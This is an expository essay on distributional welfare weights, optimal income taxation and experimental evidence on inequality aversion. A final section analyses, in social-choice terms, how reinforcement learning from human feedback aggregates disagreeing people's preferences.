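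The British government's guide to appraising projects, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), gives the formula

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. A pound counts as about 2.46 pounds for a group with half the median income, and about 41 pence for a group with twice the median. Suppose a scheme costs the richer group 10 million pounds and brings the poorer group 6 million. Without weights it loses 4 million. With them it gains 10.7 million.

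Analysts who use the weights must also show the unweighted result, so ministers can see how much of the case for a scheme depends on who benefits. HM Treasury also tells analysts to leave out, in most cases, the economic cost of raising the money through taxes, because departments' budgets are already fixed when they choose between projects. That is reasonable for comparing two projects that cost the same, but it ignores part of what redistribution costs, so a good weighted result doesn't show that the government should raise taxes to fund more such projects.

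HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) uses the same idea to compare people now with people in the future, who will probably be richer, but it sets eta at 1.0 instead of the 1.3 the Treasury uses elsewhere. Freeman and Groom accept that the two numbers could differ in principle, since inequality between people alive today isn't the same as inequality between generations, but they recommend 1.25 for both to keep the guidance simple. For a group on half the median income, that would lower the weight only from 2.46 to 2.38.

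Officials hardly ever use distributional weights. Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026), in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, examined 907 cost-benefit analyses from 2016 to 2020. Only 5 of the 489 British analyses used the weights, although the Green Book had encouraged them since 2003 and asked analysts to justify leaving them out. None of the American or European Union analyses did. The sample mostly left out taxes and public spending programmes, where officials may use weights more often.

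The United States briefly let federal agencies weight costs and benefits by income when analyzing regulations. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees these analyses, revised its guidance, Circular A-4, to allow this, with a formula like the British one and an eta of 1.4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024. In early 2025 the Trump administration ordered OMB to revoke it and go back to the 2003 version. As Cecot and colleagues note, that version encourages agencies to describe who gains and loses but doesn't mention weights.

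The think tank Equitable Growth (2023) had supported the change. It pointed to a 2019 proposal to restrict food assistance, in which billions of dollars in cuts appeared only as a "transfer" from recipients to the federal government. A transfer cancels out when every dollar counts the same, so the cuts looked costless. With weights, recipients would lose far more than taxpayers gained.

*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* warns that the weights could waste money on protecting property and treat people's lives unequally. Suppose two flood barriers cost the same. One would prevent $10 million of damage to homes whose owners have twice the median income, and the other would prevent $5 million of damage to homes whose owners have half the median income. With an eta of 1.4, the second barrier looks about three and a half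 times as valuable. Ng would build the first and help the poorer owners through taxes and transfers, which could leave both groups better off if the government actually carried them out.

The objection about lives depends on how much more richer people would pay for safety. Suppose someone with twice the median income would pay twice as much as the median person to avoid the same risk of death. Her weight is about 0.38, so her safety would count 0.76 times as much as the median person's. Someone with half the median income would pay half as much but has a weight of 2.64, so his would count 1.32 times as much. OMB's approach avoided this by assuming that the weights exactly cancel the differences in what people would pay. An agency can also avoid it by using the same value for everybody's life and applying weights only to money.

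### When people can work less

Edgeworth's rule of smallest total sacrifice, if carried far enough, leaves everyone with the same income. This assumes that people keep earning as much as before. If a thousand people share all their earnings equally, someone who earns an extra 1,000 dollars keeps only one dollar, so she may well decide to work less.

A small example shows what the sum rule recommends once people can respond. Suppose that Ann can work and Ben can't. Amounts are in thousands of dollars. For Ann, the effort of earning z is as bad as losing z²/200, so each additional thousand costs her more effort than the last. Each person's utility is the square root of what they have left, after subtracting the cost of Ann's effort. Without any tax, Ann earns 100. If the government takes a share t of her earnings and gives it to Ben, she stops working when the effort of earning another dollar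 outweighs the part she keeps. That happens at

z = 100(1 − t)

| Tax rate | Ann earns | Ben receives | Ann has left after tax and effort | Total utility | Rule that picks this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 7.07 | Wealth |
| 21% | 78.9 | 16.7 | 31.1 | 9.66 | Sum |
| 25% | 75 | 18.8 | 28.1 | 9.63 | Nash |
| 33% | 66.7 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 9.43 | Maximin |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 8.54 | None (largest revenue) |
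| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

If Ann earned 100 whatever the tax, the sum rule would set the tax at 25 per cent. Each of them would then have 25, as in Edgeworth's levelling, and total utility would be 10. If she can work less, the sum rule sets the tax at 21 per cent, which leaves Ann well ahead of Ben. Raising it to 33 per cent would make them equal, but Ann would lose 0.86 units of utility and Ben would gain only 0.63. The sum rule therefore allows an inequality when removing it would reduce total utility.

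Ann is unusually responsive, since her earnings fall by 1 per cent whenever the share she keeps falls by 1 per cent. The sum rule would come closer to equality if she responded less or if eta were higher. If utility were the logarithm of what each person has left, the sum rule would give a rate of 25 per cent, as the Nash rule does here.

The economist James Mirrlees worked out the general problem in a 1971 article, *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*. In his model, people differ in how much they can produce in an hour, but the government sees only what they earn. If it could see ability directly and followed the sum rule, then under common assumptions it would give everyone the same amount to spend and make the most productive people work the longest, because their hours produce the most. The most productive people would therefore end up worse off than everybody else.

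Since the government sees only earnings, able people can escape this by working less and passing for less able ones. A workable tax has to reward them for earning more, which leaves them better off. In Mirrlees's numerical examples, the best tax was close to a flat rate combined with a payment to people who earned little or nothing. He had expected a utilitarian analysis to support high tax rates, and was surprised that it didn't.

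In his model, the best rate can still be high at the bottom, where the government withdraws benefits as people start to earn. If an extra dollar does three times as much good for people without work as on average, and people respond moderately to incentives, the best withdrawal rate in a standard version of the model is 80 per cent. Withdrawing benefits quickly keeps the money for those who need it most, and the people it discourages from working would not have earned much anyway.

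### How high should the top rate be?

The economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez reached a very different conclusion about the rich in *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (2011). Their formula for the top rate is

τ = 1 / (1 + a × e)

Here e is the percentage by which top earners' incomes fall when the share they keep of each extra dollar falls by 1 per cent, and a measures how thin the top tail of the income distribution is. It equals the average income of people above the threshold for the top rate, divided by that average minus the threshold. If the top rate starts at 400,000 dollars and people above that earn 1.2 million on average, a is 1.2 million divided by 800,000, or 1.5. With an e of 0.25, the formula gives a top rate of about 73 per cent.

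Suppose the rate is 40 per cent and the government raises it by one point. If nobody reacts, the average top earner pays 1 per cent of 800,000 dollars, or 8,000 dollars, more. But she now keeps 59 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, a drop of about 1.67 per cent, so she earns about 0.42 per cent, or 5,000 dollars, less. The government loses 40 per cent of that, or 2,000 dollars, and still gains 6,000. At a rate of 73 per cent, the same one-point rise makes her earn about 11,000 dollars less, and the government loses about 8,000 dollars in tax, as much as the higher rate brings in.

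The 73 per cent is therefore the rate that raises the most money from top earners. As the Cato Institute's critique *Optimal Top Tax Rates* stresses, it covers all taxes on an extra dollar of earnings, including payroll, sales and state taxes as well as federal income tax. The critique also argues that, with more realistic numbers, American top rates are already too high. The result is sensitive to e, dropping to 57 per cent if e is 0.5 instead of 0.25, and to 40 per cent if e is 1.

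Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2011), in *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, argue that e combines three reactions to a higher tax. Top earners may work less, avoid the tax, or bargain less hard for pay. In their view, only the first limits how high the rate should go. Governments can reduce avoidance by closing loopholes. If half of an e of 0.25 is avoidance and the government stops it completely, the formula gives a rate of 84 per cent. And when an executive stops pushing for a raise that would have come out of other people's pay, her income falls but the economy loses nothing.

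Mirrlees's model implies that the very highest earner should face a marginal rate of zero, which seems to contradict all this. Suppose she earns 10 million dollars. Dropping the rate to zero on anything above that costs the government nothing, since nobody earns more, and she may work a little longer. In the formula, when the threshold is just below her income, the average income of people above it is barely higher than the threshold, so a is enormous and the rate is close to zero. But this applies only to one person, and the government doesn't know in advance how much she will earn. Diamond and Saez consider the result irrelevant to policy.

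Raising as much money as possible from the rich sounds like something only maximin would recommend, because it gives no weight to what they lose. The sum rule does give their losses some weight. If g is the good that a dollar does for top earners, compared with the good it does where the government spends it, the best rate becomes

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

With an eta of 1, a dollar does a twentieth as much good for someone living on 600,000 dollars as for someone living on 30,000. Setting g at this value, 0.05, lowers the top tax rate only from 73 per cent to 72. Utilitarians and people who give extra priority to the worst off would therefore choose almost the same tax rate for the very rich, provided that they agree on how top earners respond. The wealth rule counts every dollar equally, so g is 1 and the formula gives a rate of zero.

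## Do people object to unequal well-being or to unequal money?

Supporters of the sum rule and the priority view can agree that a dollar does less good for the rich. They disagree about whether a unit of well-being also matters less when it goes to someone who already has a lot of it. Much of the evidence that it does comes from people's reactions to examples, and some defenders of the sum rule believe those reactions are mistaken. They argue that people are used to dividing money, so they treat units of well-being like dollars and discount them a second time.

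### Discounting twice

*The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023), part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, compares two societies of 1,000 people. In the first, everyone has a well-being of 45. In the second, 500 people are at 80 and 500 are at 20. Total well-being is 45,000 in the first and 50,000 in the second, so the unequal society ranks higher under the sum rule, which many people find wrong.

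Someone with a gamma of 0.5 ranks the two societies equally, because the square roots of 20 and 80 average about 6.7, which is also the square root of 45. Anyone with a higher gamma discounts enough to reverse the ranking and prefers the equal society.

MacAskill and his co-authors doubt that most people who prefer the equal society have judged that well-being matters less at higher levels. They quote the psychologist Joshua Greene, who points out that people often count apples or money but rarely put numbers on the quality of their experiences. When people try to imagine a distribution of well-being, "it's very hard not to think of distributions of stuff". Someone who sees the number 80 may think of a person with plenty, who would hardly miss a few units, which would be sensible if the units were dollars. But the 80 measures how well the person's life goes, so it already accounts for how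 little an extra dollar does for her.

They also suggest that people learn a norm in favour of equality because equal shares usually do the most good. The norm may still shape people's reactions in the rare cases where equal shares don't.

To correct for the confusion, MacAskill and colleagues restate the choice in terms of money. In the equal society, everyone gets 13,500 dollars. In the unequal society, half the people get 10,000 dollars and half get 50,000. They think the unequal society is no longer obviously the wrong choice.

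That seems right, but 13,500 dollars is too low. If utility is the logarithm of income, and 10,000 dollars gives a well-being of 20 and 50,000 gives 80, then a well-being of 45 takes about 19,600 dollars, and 13,500 gives only about 31. The published figures would be correct only if eta were about 2.6, well above most estimates. Even with an eta of 1.5, the equal income should be about 16,900. If the alternative is 19,600 dollars for everyone, the poorer half lose nearly half their income in the unequal society, and more readers will probably hesitate. The argument about confusion could still be correct, but the example makes the sum rule look better than it should.

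### Rating goods and rating utilities

Greene and Baron (2001) tested the idea directly in two studies, reported in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*. People judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were. They also rated how good each outcome would be for an individual, and then judged distributions described by these ratings instead of by dollars or years.

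People gave less weight to differences at the high end of the scale for both utility ratings and goods, and the effect was about equally strong. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they were consistently giving priority to the worse off. Suppose a woman thinks that utility is the square root of income, and also values utility by its square root. She should then value income by its fourth root, which is a much heavier discount than she applies to utility. The results look more like people applying one rule of thumb to whatever numbers they saw.

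In one experiment, people were also averse to risk when a gamble's outcomes were given as utility ratings. If the ratings were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which MacAskill and colleagues treat as the standard measure of well-being, this risk aversion would be a mistake by definition.

But a person who rates an income at 80 out of 100 probably isn't thinking about gambles. She may reasonably doubt that going from 80 to 90 is as large an improvement as going from 10 to 20. The experiments can't separate this doubt about the stated utilities from confusion. They also don't show what people would think about inequality if they distinguished money from well-being; people might discount well-being less, or realise they had been discounting money too little.

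Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, offer a different explanation of why people depart from the sum rule. They note that people make non-utilitarian judgements about health care and punishment as well as income, and suggest that moral judgement is generally non-utilitarian. If they are right, people who favour the worse off aren't trying and failing to maximise the total.

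### Choosing an income rule without knowing your place

Other experimenters have studied what people choose when they don't know which position they will occupy. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought that Harsanyi and Rawls had reached different answers partly because each was reasoning alone. They had groups in a laboratory discuss principles for distributing income and observed whether each group could agree on one. Researchers in Poland repeated the initial experiments.

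Groups were able to agree, and they overwhelmingly preferred to maximise the average income subject to an income floor. Few wanted to maximise the lowest income. In later experiments, 470 people ranked four principles, and only 11 per cent put maximising the lowest income first. Wolf and Lenger (2013) similarly found in *Choosing Inequality*, an experiment on social immobility, that people generally accepted stark inequality if there was a strong income floor.

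This is some evidence against the idea that maximin describes what people want, although nobody in a laboratory risks the intolerable positions Rawls had in mind. It is much weaker evidence against the sum rule, because the groups were distributing money. Suppose each of the following incomes would go to a third of the population.

| Scheme | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
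| Without a floor | 12,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 34,000 |
| With a floor | 20,000 | 28,000 | 45,000 | 31,000 |

If someone's utility is the logarithm of her income and she has an equal chance of each position, the first scheme is worth about as much to her as a guaranteed $27,800, and the second about as much as $29,300. She picks the second out of self-interest, as Harsanyi's observer would. Someone who cares about equality, or believes everyone has a right to a minimum, would pick it too.

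The experiments therefore can't separate inequality aversion from risk aversion. *Biases in choices about fairness* reports that the two increase together in the mathematics of utility functions, and that studies have found that people with more of one tend to have more of the other.

People's attitudes to risk and inequality are not identical. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* uses hypothetical choices to estimate how sharply people's utility functions bend, with separate questions about risk, saving, altruism and how much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one. The median estimates range from 0.6 to 13.2 depending on the type of question. If all the answers reflected the same utility function, the medians should be much closer together.

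Comparing choices made before and after people learn their roles doesn't solve the problem either. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) surveys such experiments and reports that several find a difference, while others find mixed effects or none. Where there is a difference, people tend to be more generous before they know their role. They may have no position to protect yet, or they may fear ending up in the bad one.

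### Dividing life satisfaction

A better test would distribute something closer to well-being and separately measure people's caution about their own lives. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, 2025) did this with 300 people in the UK, using quotas for age, sex and political party.

Participants read descriptions of five lives, from someone with a job she loves and a close family to someone who is lonely and too ill to work. They rated from 0 to 10 how satisfied each person would be, and the median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Half the participants gave the ratings before making choices and half gave them afterwards, but the order made no systematic difference.

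In the personal choices, participants imagined a medical decision between one of these lives for certain and a gamble that could lead to a better or worse one. In the choices for society, they imagined being a policymaker choosing between two policies. One gave everybody the same life, while the other made most people better off and some worse off. The policy would affect the participants too, but they didn't know whether they would be among those better or worse off.

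The chance of the worse outcome began at one in two and fell to one in five, one in ten and so on, until the participant accepted the gamble. If p is the chance at which someone is indifferent, she gives a loss

(1 − p)/p

times as much weight as a gain. Someone who is neutral about risk in well-being has a ratio of 1 when the two steps are equally large.

Leaving out choices that involved death, the median ratio was 2.2 for personal choices and 4.0 for choices about society. About 79 per cent of participants were averse to personal risk and 87 per cent to inequality in society, and 73 per cent were at least as averse to inequality as to risk. Neither attitude was related to people's politics.

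The personal result is weaker than it looks because the questions were coarse. A perfectly neutral person has no reason to accept an even chance of moving one step up or down. If she refuses it but accepts the next gamble, which has a one-in-five chance of losing, the method gives her a ratio of 2.2. The median ratio was also 2.2, so many participants may have been close to neutral about their own lives.

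The aversion to inequality is harder to explain this way. In the choice around the middle life, the typical participant refused the unequal policy when one person in five would lose and accepted it when one in ten would. By the median ratings, the policy she refused would move life satisfaction from 6 to 8 for four fifths of the population and from 6 to 4 for the rest, raising the average from 6 to 7.2.

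The same people made both kinds of choice, so caution about their own lives can't easily account for all of their aversion to inequality. Doubts about the scale don't easily explain the difference, because if the step from 4 to 6 is really larger than the step from 6 to 8, this should affect personal choices too. Double discounting doesn't easily explain it, either. If people simply mistook points of satisfaction for dollars, they should discount them about equally in both settings, since Greene and Baron found that people were averse to risk for utility as well as for money.

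Something other than concern for equality could still explain the difference. The personal choices always came first and had a medical setting. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that people may take more care with others' lives because they don't know what risks those others would accept.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45 in 2023. Cooper and colleagues calculate from participants' choices for society that the actual distribution is only as good as everyone being at 6.5 or 5.7, depending on how they combine people's answers. Participants' choices for themselves give 7.0 or 6.8. But people tend to treat very small probabilities as larger than they are, and a typical correction for this shrinks the largest gap below the average from about 1.8 points to 0.7.

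### Dividing years of health

Surveys about health don't use gambles. Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, asked Americans to choose between two government programmes. They told participants that the poorest fifth could expect 58 years of healthy life and the richest fifth 72. Programme A would add 3 years for the poorest and 7 for the richest. Programme B would add 3 years for the richest. For the poorest, it would add 8 years in the first question and one year less in each question after that, down to 2.

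The point at which someone switched from B to A shows how much total health she would give up to narrow the gap. Of 965 people, 440 gave consistent answers.

| Group | Gain for the poorest at which A and B are equally good | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the rich | More than 7 years | 32.7% |
| Maximises total health | 7 years | 1.4% |
| Gives extra weight to the poor | Between 3 and 7 years | 20.7% |
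| Maximin | 3 years | 4.3% |
| Strict egalitarian | Less than 3 years | 40.9% |

Only six people followed the sum rule for health. The median respondent weighted a year of health for the poorest fifth about six to seven times as heavily as a year for the richest fifth. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, found almost the same median weight among 244 people.

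There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. In the American survey, 132 people chose programme A every time and 154 chose B every time, together 65 per cent of the consistent answers. The first group turned down a programme with both a larger total and a smaller gap. The second group preferred B even when it was worse for rich and poor alike, so they appear to accept levelling down. Some may hold these views sincerely, but others may have clicked the same answer all seven times to finish quickly. People who took longer over the questionnaire were somewhat less averse to inequality.

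Studies of this type often find many strict egalitarians, and *E‐learning and health inequality aversion* reports that they are sometimes a majority. It also warns that the way researchers frame the questions can affect the answers, because people have a limited ability to process information.

These surveys come closer than the income experiments to separating concern for equality from caution, since respondents aren't choosing a gamble for themselves. Years of healthy life are also easier to imagine than units of utility. Each further year might do a person less good than the one before, but it is hard to believe that this alone explains the median answer, since a year of health would have to do about seven times as much good for someone with 58 healthy years as for someone with 72.

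However, the groups also differ in income. A respondent may want to give the poor more health to make up for having less money, so this choice is weak evidence that they object to unequal health itself. Researchers can test this by giving the groups neutral labels. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a systematic review, found evidence of aversion to inequality in life expectancy in 11 of 15 studies, evidence against it in two, and no clear answer in the other two. Aversion was stronger when the groups were socioeconomic, but people were also averse to inequality between neutrally labelled groups. So income differences seem to explain only part of this aversion.

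### If the intuition is a mistake

If further experiments showed that people prefer the equal society of 45s only because they confuse well-being with money, their preference would not be evidence against the sum rule. It wouldn't be evidence for the rule either, because discrediting one objection to a rule doesn't show that the rule is right.

Doubts about whether people can think in units of well-being also apply to intuitions that support the sum rule. Someone who can't help picturing "stuff" when she hears about units may find it obvious that a gain of 3 units matters equally whoever receives it, because 3 apples are 3 apples whoever gets them. Defenders of the sum rule can't dismiss the intuition against unequal well-being for this reason and still rely on this one.

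Supporters of the priority view can state their position without mentioning money or any other resource. Nagel's parent, for example, can choose the city for the handicapped child's sake without confusing well-being with income. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their objections to valuing equality for its own sake leave open the choice between the sum rule and the priority view.

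The double-discounting argument can still lower the gamma that someone should accept. If part of her preference for equal well-being came from thinking about money, she should give less extra weight to the worse off once she notices this. But she has no reason to lower gamma to zero unless she thinks the whole preference came from this confusion, or has some other argument for adding up utilities, such as Harsanyi's. Similarly, *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin uncompelling, but concludes that the sum of utilities is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise.

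## What a system trained on many people's preferences maximises

Companies that build language models also have to combine many people's preferences, and they mostly do it without choosing a welfare function. After training a model on a huge amount of text, developers use human judgements to improve its replies. But people disagree about which replies are better. If one reader wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, developers who train a single model on both readers' judgements are trading one preference off against the other.

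### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how it usually works:

1. People see a question and two replies to it, and each person picks the reply she prefers.
2. Developers pool these choices and use them to fit a reward model, a second program that gives every reply a score.
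3. They train the language model to write replies with high scores, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original.

In the second step, developers usually assume that the chance of someone picking reply y over reply z is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

where r is the score. This is the Bradley-Terry model. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 4 gives 98 per cent. The best-fitting scores are the ones that make people's actual choices most likely.

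The formula has a single set of scores for everybody, so it treats disagreement as random error. If 60 per cent of people firmly want the short answer and 40 per cent firmly want the long one, the scores are the same as if everyone slightly preferred the short answer and picked it 60 per cent of the time.

The third step can make a reply with a narrow lead appear almost every time. With enough training, the probability of each reply is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where a weaker penalty means a larger β. If two replies were equally likely at first and r is 0.5 higher for one, that reply appears 62 per cent of the time when β is 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 10.

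### A voting rule that nobody chose

Suppose 55 people out of 100 rank three replies X, Y, Z, in that order, and the other 45 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats both Y and Z by 55 to 45, and Y beats Z by 100 to 0. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for X, 0.53 for Y and −0.99 for Z. Y gets the highest score even though most people prefer X. The scores imply that people would pick Y over X 63 per cent of the time, but only 45 per cent of them do.

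This happens because the best fit makes each reply's average predicted win rate equal to its actual one, so a reply with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Y wins 72.5 per cent of its comparisons, X 55 per cent and Z 22.5 per cent. Ranking options by their average win rate is the Borda count, a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. It favours replies that nearly everyone finds acceptable over replies that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes.

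Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell pointed this out for language models in 2023, though Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. The result holds in an ideal case, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for every reply. Later work has found several ways training can depart from it or go wrong.

Many developers first reduce the choices on each pair to a majority verdict. This changes the winner here, even though it looks like tidying the data. The scores then follow Copeland's rule, which counts how many other replies each one beats. X beats two, Y beats one and Z beats none, so X now comes first.

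The ranking also depends on which replies are in the pool. If it contains ten near-identical versions of Y, and people split evenly between them, each version wins only about 54 per cent of its comparisons, and X moves ahead with 55 per cent. One remedy is to give less weight to replies that resemble many others, but somebody has to decide which replies count as similar.

A real reward model can't score every reply independently, because it has to generalise to replies that nobody has judged. Researchers proved in 2024 that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted scores can rank one reply above another even when everyone prefers the second. The sum rule can't do this, because the total rises whenever everyone gains.

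### When the scores match total utility

Comparisons leave out how strongly people prefer one reply to another, so they can't show whether Y is the best reply under the sum rule. Suppose the 55 people get utilities of 10, 9 and 0 from X, Y and Z, and the other 45 get 0, 10 and 5. Total utility is 550 with X and 945 with Y. Now suppose the 55 get 10, 1 and 0, and the 45 get 8, 10 and 9. Everyone's ranking is the same as before, so the Borda count picks Y in both cases, but total utility is now 910 with X and 505 with Y.

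In the ideal case, the scores rank replies by total utility under at least two conditions. One is that everyone has the same utility function and chooses as the formula predicts. The scores then equal that function, apart from a constant. Another is that the chance of picking a reply rises linearly with its lead in utility, so that each reply's average win rate rises with its average utility.

The Bradley-Terry curve is nearly straight for weak preferences but flattens for strong ones. Someone who prefers reply A to reply B by 2 units picks it 88 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers it by 4 units picks it 98 per cent of the time, so doubling the strength of the preference adds only 10 percentage points. Suppose one person prefers A by 4 units and two people prefer B by 1.5 units each. A gives 1 unit more total utility than B, but it wins only 45 per cent of comparisons, so B gets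 the higher score.

Halpern and colleagues report how much total utility can be lost this way in the worst case. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and someone who prefers a reply by d units picks it as often as a score lead of c × d would predict. A larger c means that people choose more consistently. When c is large, the best reply can give at least about c times as much total utility as the Borda winner. No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio much below c/2. The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent, because a person who sometimes picks the reply she likes less reveals how close the two are. We can infer little about the typical loss from these worst cases.

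One method, Nash learning from human feedback, does reach the c/2 limit. Instead of using scores, it looks for a random mixture of replies that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mixture. It is named after John Nash's idea of equilibrium in games and is unrelated to the Nash rule, which multiplies people's utilities.

The result is different if the trained model picks each reply with its predicted probability instead of always favouring the higher-scoring one. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a reply's features and that the questions in training match those in use. They prove that pooled training then gives each person the same expected utility she would get if someone were drawn at random for each question and that person's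 choice were followed.

Following a randomly chosen person's preference ignores how much each person has at stake. If a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, this can lose almost all of the achievable total utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model replies, and generally didn't find it.

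### What an even split hides

Suppose 100 people compare two replies and 50 pick each. They might all be indifferent and have picked at random, or half might strongly prefer one reply and half the other. If the opposing preferences are equally strong, the sum rule ranks the replies equally in both cases, so we can apply it without knowing which case is true.

A rule that accounts for inequality can't always be applied using only people's choices between replies. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one reply gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The Nash rule ranks the first higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. People split 50/50 between the two replies and would still do so if the replies swapped places, so we can't tell from the split which reply gives people more equal utilities.

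Asking other people other questions doesn't necessarily help. Imagine two populations. In the length population, half the people want long replies, half want short ones, and nobody cares about tone. In the tone population, half want formal replies, half want informal ones, and nobody cares about length. Each person answers one question, and picks at random if they have no preference. Every possible comparison splits 50/50 in both populations, even if a million people answer.

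Someone who wants to avoid unequal results needs to know which population she is dealing with. A long reply in a neutral tone pleases half of the length population and annoys the other half, but leaves everyone in the tone population equally satisfied. A formal reply of medium length divides the tone population instead, and leaves everyone in the length population equally satisfied. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) use a more general version of this example to prove that one comparison per person can't reveal how widely utilities are spread.

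### What richer data would reveal

Asking each person two questions solves the problem. One question offers a long formal reply or a short informal one, and the other offers a long informal reply or a short formal one. Each question still splits both populations evenly, but everyone in the length population picks the same length both times, while everyone in the tone population picks one long reply and one short one.

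Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough, in principle, to work out the whole distribution of preferences. Developers could then apply whichever welfare function they liked. The proof assumes that:

- Each person's utility is a weighted sum of the reply's features.
- Developers can find pairs of replies that differ in any combination of features they want to ask about.
- Everyone's weights have the same overall size, so nobody has stronger preferences than anyone else across the board.

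Under the same assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to apply the sum rule. Developers ask each person about a randomly chosen pair and record how the reply she picked differs from the one she rejected. On average, these differences point in the direction of her weights. Averaging the differences over many people therefore gives the average weights, apart from a known factor, and developers can use these to calculate the average utility of any reply.

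The assumption about overall size resolves the apparent conflict with the example in which one person prefers A by 4 units and two prefer B by 1.5. Under that assumption, if the first person cares so much about the difference between A and B, she must care less about other things, and random comparisons will reveal this. If she actually cares more about everything, her consistent choices look just like those of someone with mild preferences, so the result depends on assuming a common scale instead of finding one.

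Another option is to ask people how strong their preferences are. None of the 100 indifferent people would say they strongly prefer one reply, and all of the 100 divided people would. Ge and colleagues prove that one such answer per person is also enough to recover the whole distribution, for almost any definition of "strongly". But the definition has to be the same for everyone, and people may well use the word differently.

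Halpern and colleagues say developers could also ask people to pick the best of three replies, or record how long they take to choose. If people decide faster when they care more, response times would help to distinguish a group that is indifferent from one that is divided, though some people take longer because they read slowly.

Collecting information about the strength of people's preferences also gives them an incentive to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when pooled training counts only which reply people prefer, nobody has a reason to lie about it. When the strength of reported preferences also affects the result, a person can always do better by overstating how strong hers are.

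### Penalising spread and multiplying utilities

Once developers know how preferences are distributed, they can aim at something other than the sum. One objective that Ge and colleagues analyse is

average utility − α × standard deviation of utility

where α sets the penalty for spread. If one reply gives everyone 5 and another gives half the people 9 and half 3, the second has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. It wins if α is 0.25 and loses if α is 0.5.

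This objective needs two comparisons from each person and many more people. According to the proven bounds, halving the error takes four times as many people for the sum and sixteen times as many for the penalised version. Ge and colleagues didn't train a model on the objective, so they didn't measure its effect on total utility or on the worst-off.

The penalty can also lower the objective when one person gains and nobody loses. Suppose 100 people are all at 5 and one of them rises to 6. The average rises to 5.01, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 0.1, so with an α of 0.5 the objective falls from 5 to about 4.96. Most egalitarians can at least answer the levelling-down objection by saying that they would reject levelling down overall, but someone who follows this formula would sometimes have to recommend it.

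The Nash rule avoids this, because a product of positive utilities rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses. Ge and colleagues estimate it from the averages of utility, its square, its cube and so on. If nobody's utility is more than four times anyone else's, the first two averages give an answer within about 4 per cent. If the highest utility can be a hundred times the lowest, the same accuracy requires 14 averages. With 15 features, the proof then requires far more people than there are in the world, although a better method might need fewer.

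Both objectives also depend on people's levels of utility, which can't be inferred from their choices between replies. If Ann's utility were 10 units higher for every reply, she would make the same choices. Ge and colleagues' model rules out such differences by making utility depend only on the reply.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, trained a model on a formula like the Nash rule, √(U × L), but it balances the user against the model rather than one user against another. U is the user's score, with half its weight on the quality of the answer and half on brevity and speed. L, which they call the model's welfare, gives 40 per cent of its weight to quality, 20 per cent to length and 40 per cent to whether the model reasoned about the conversation as a game in the required format.

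They used 9,000 questions from four existing datasets, keeping a tenth for testing, and had a larger language model judge most of the answers. They report that this measure of welfare was 7.2 per cent higher than with other training methods, and the quality of answers 4.9 per cent higher. The first figure is weak evidence that people were better off, because the training aimed to raise that same measure. A user study in which people's satisfaction rose by 11.3 per cent is better evidence, but an average across users doesn't show whether the least satisfied gained anything.

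### Setting a floor under each person's utility

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep maximising total utility, which they justify by Harsanyi's theorem, but they limit harm by requiring that nobody's utility falls below a chosen floor. On their scale, zero is the utility a person would get if the system picked between replies at random.

Suppose a system serves 100 people. On some questions it has to choose between a long and a short reply, and on others between a formal and an informal one. Ninety people gain 1 unit if it always picks the long reply and lose 0.3 if it always picks the formal one. The other ten lose 2 units if it always picks the long reply and gain 2 if it always picks the formal one. Always picking the short or the informal reply reverses the corresponding gains and losses.

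| Method | Long replies | Formal replies | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 100% | 0% | 1.3 | −4 | 77 |
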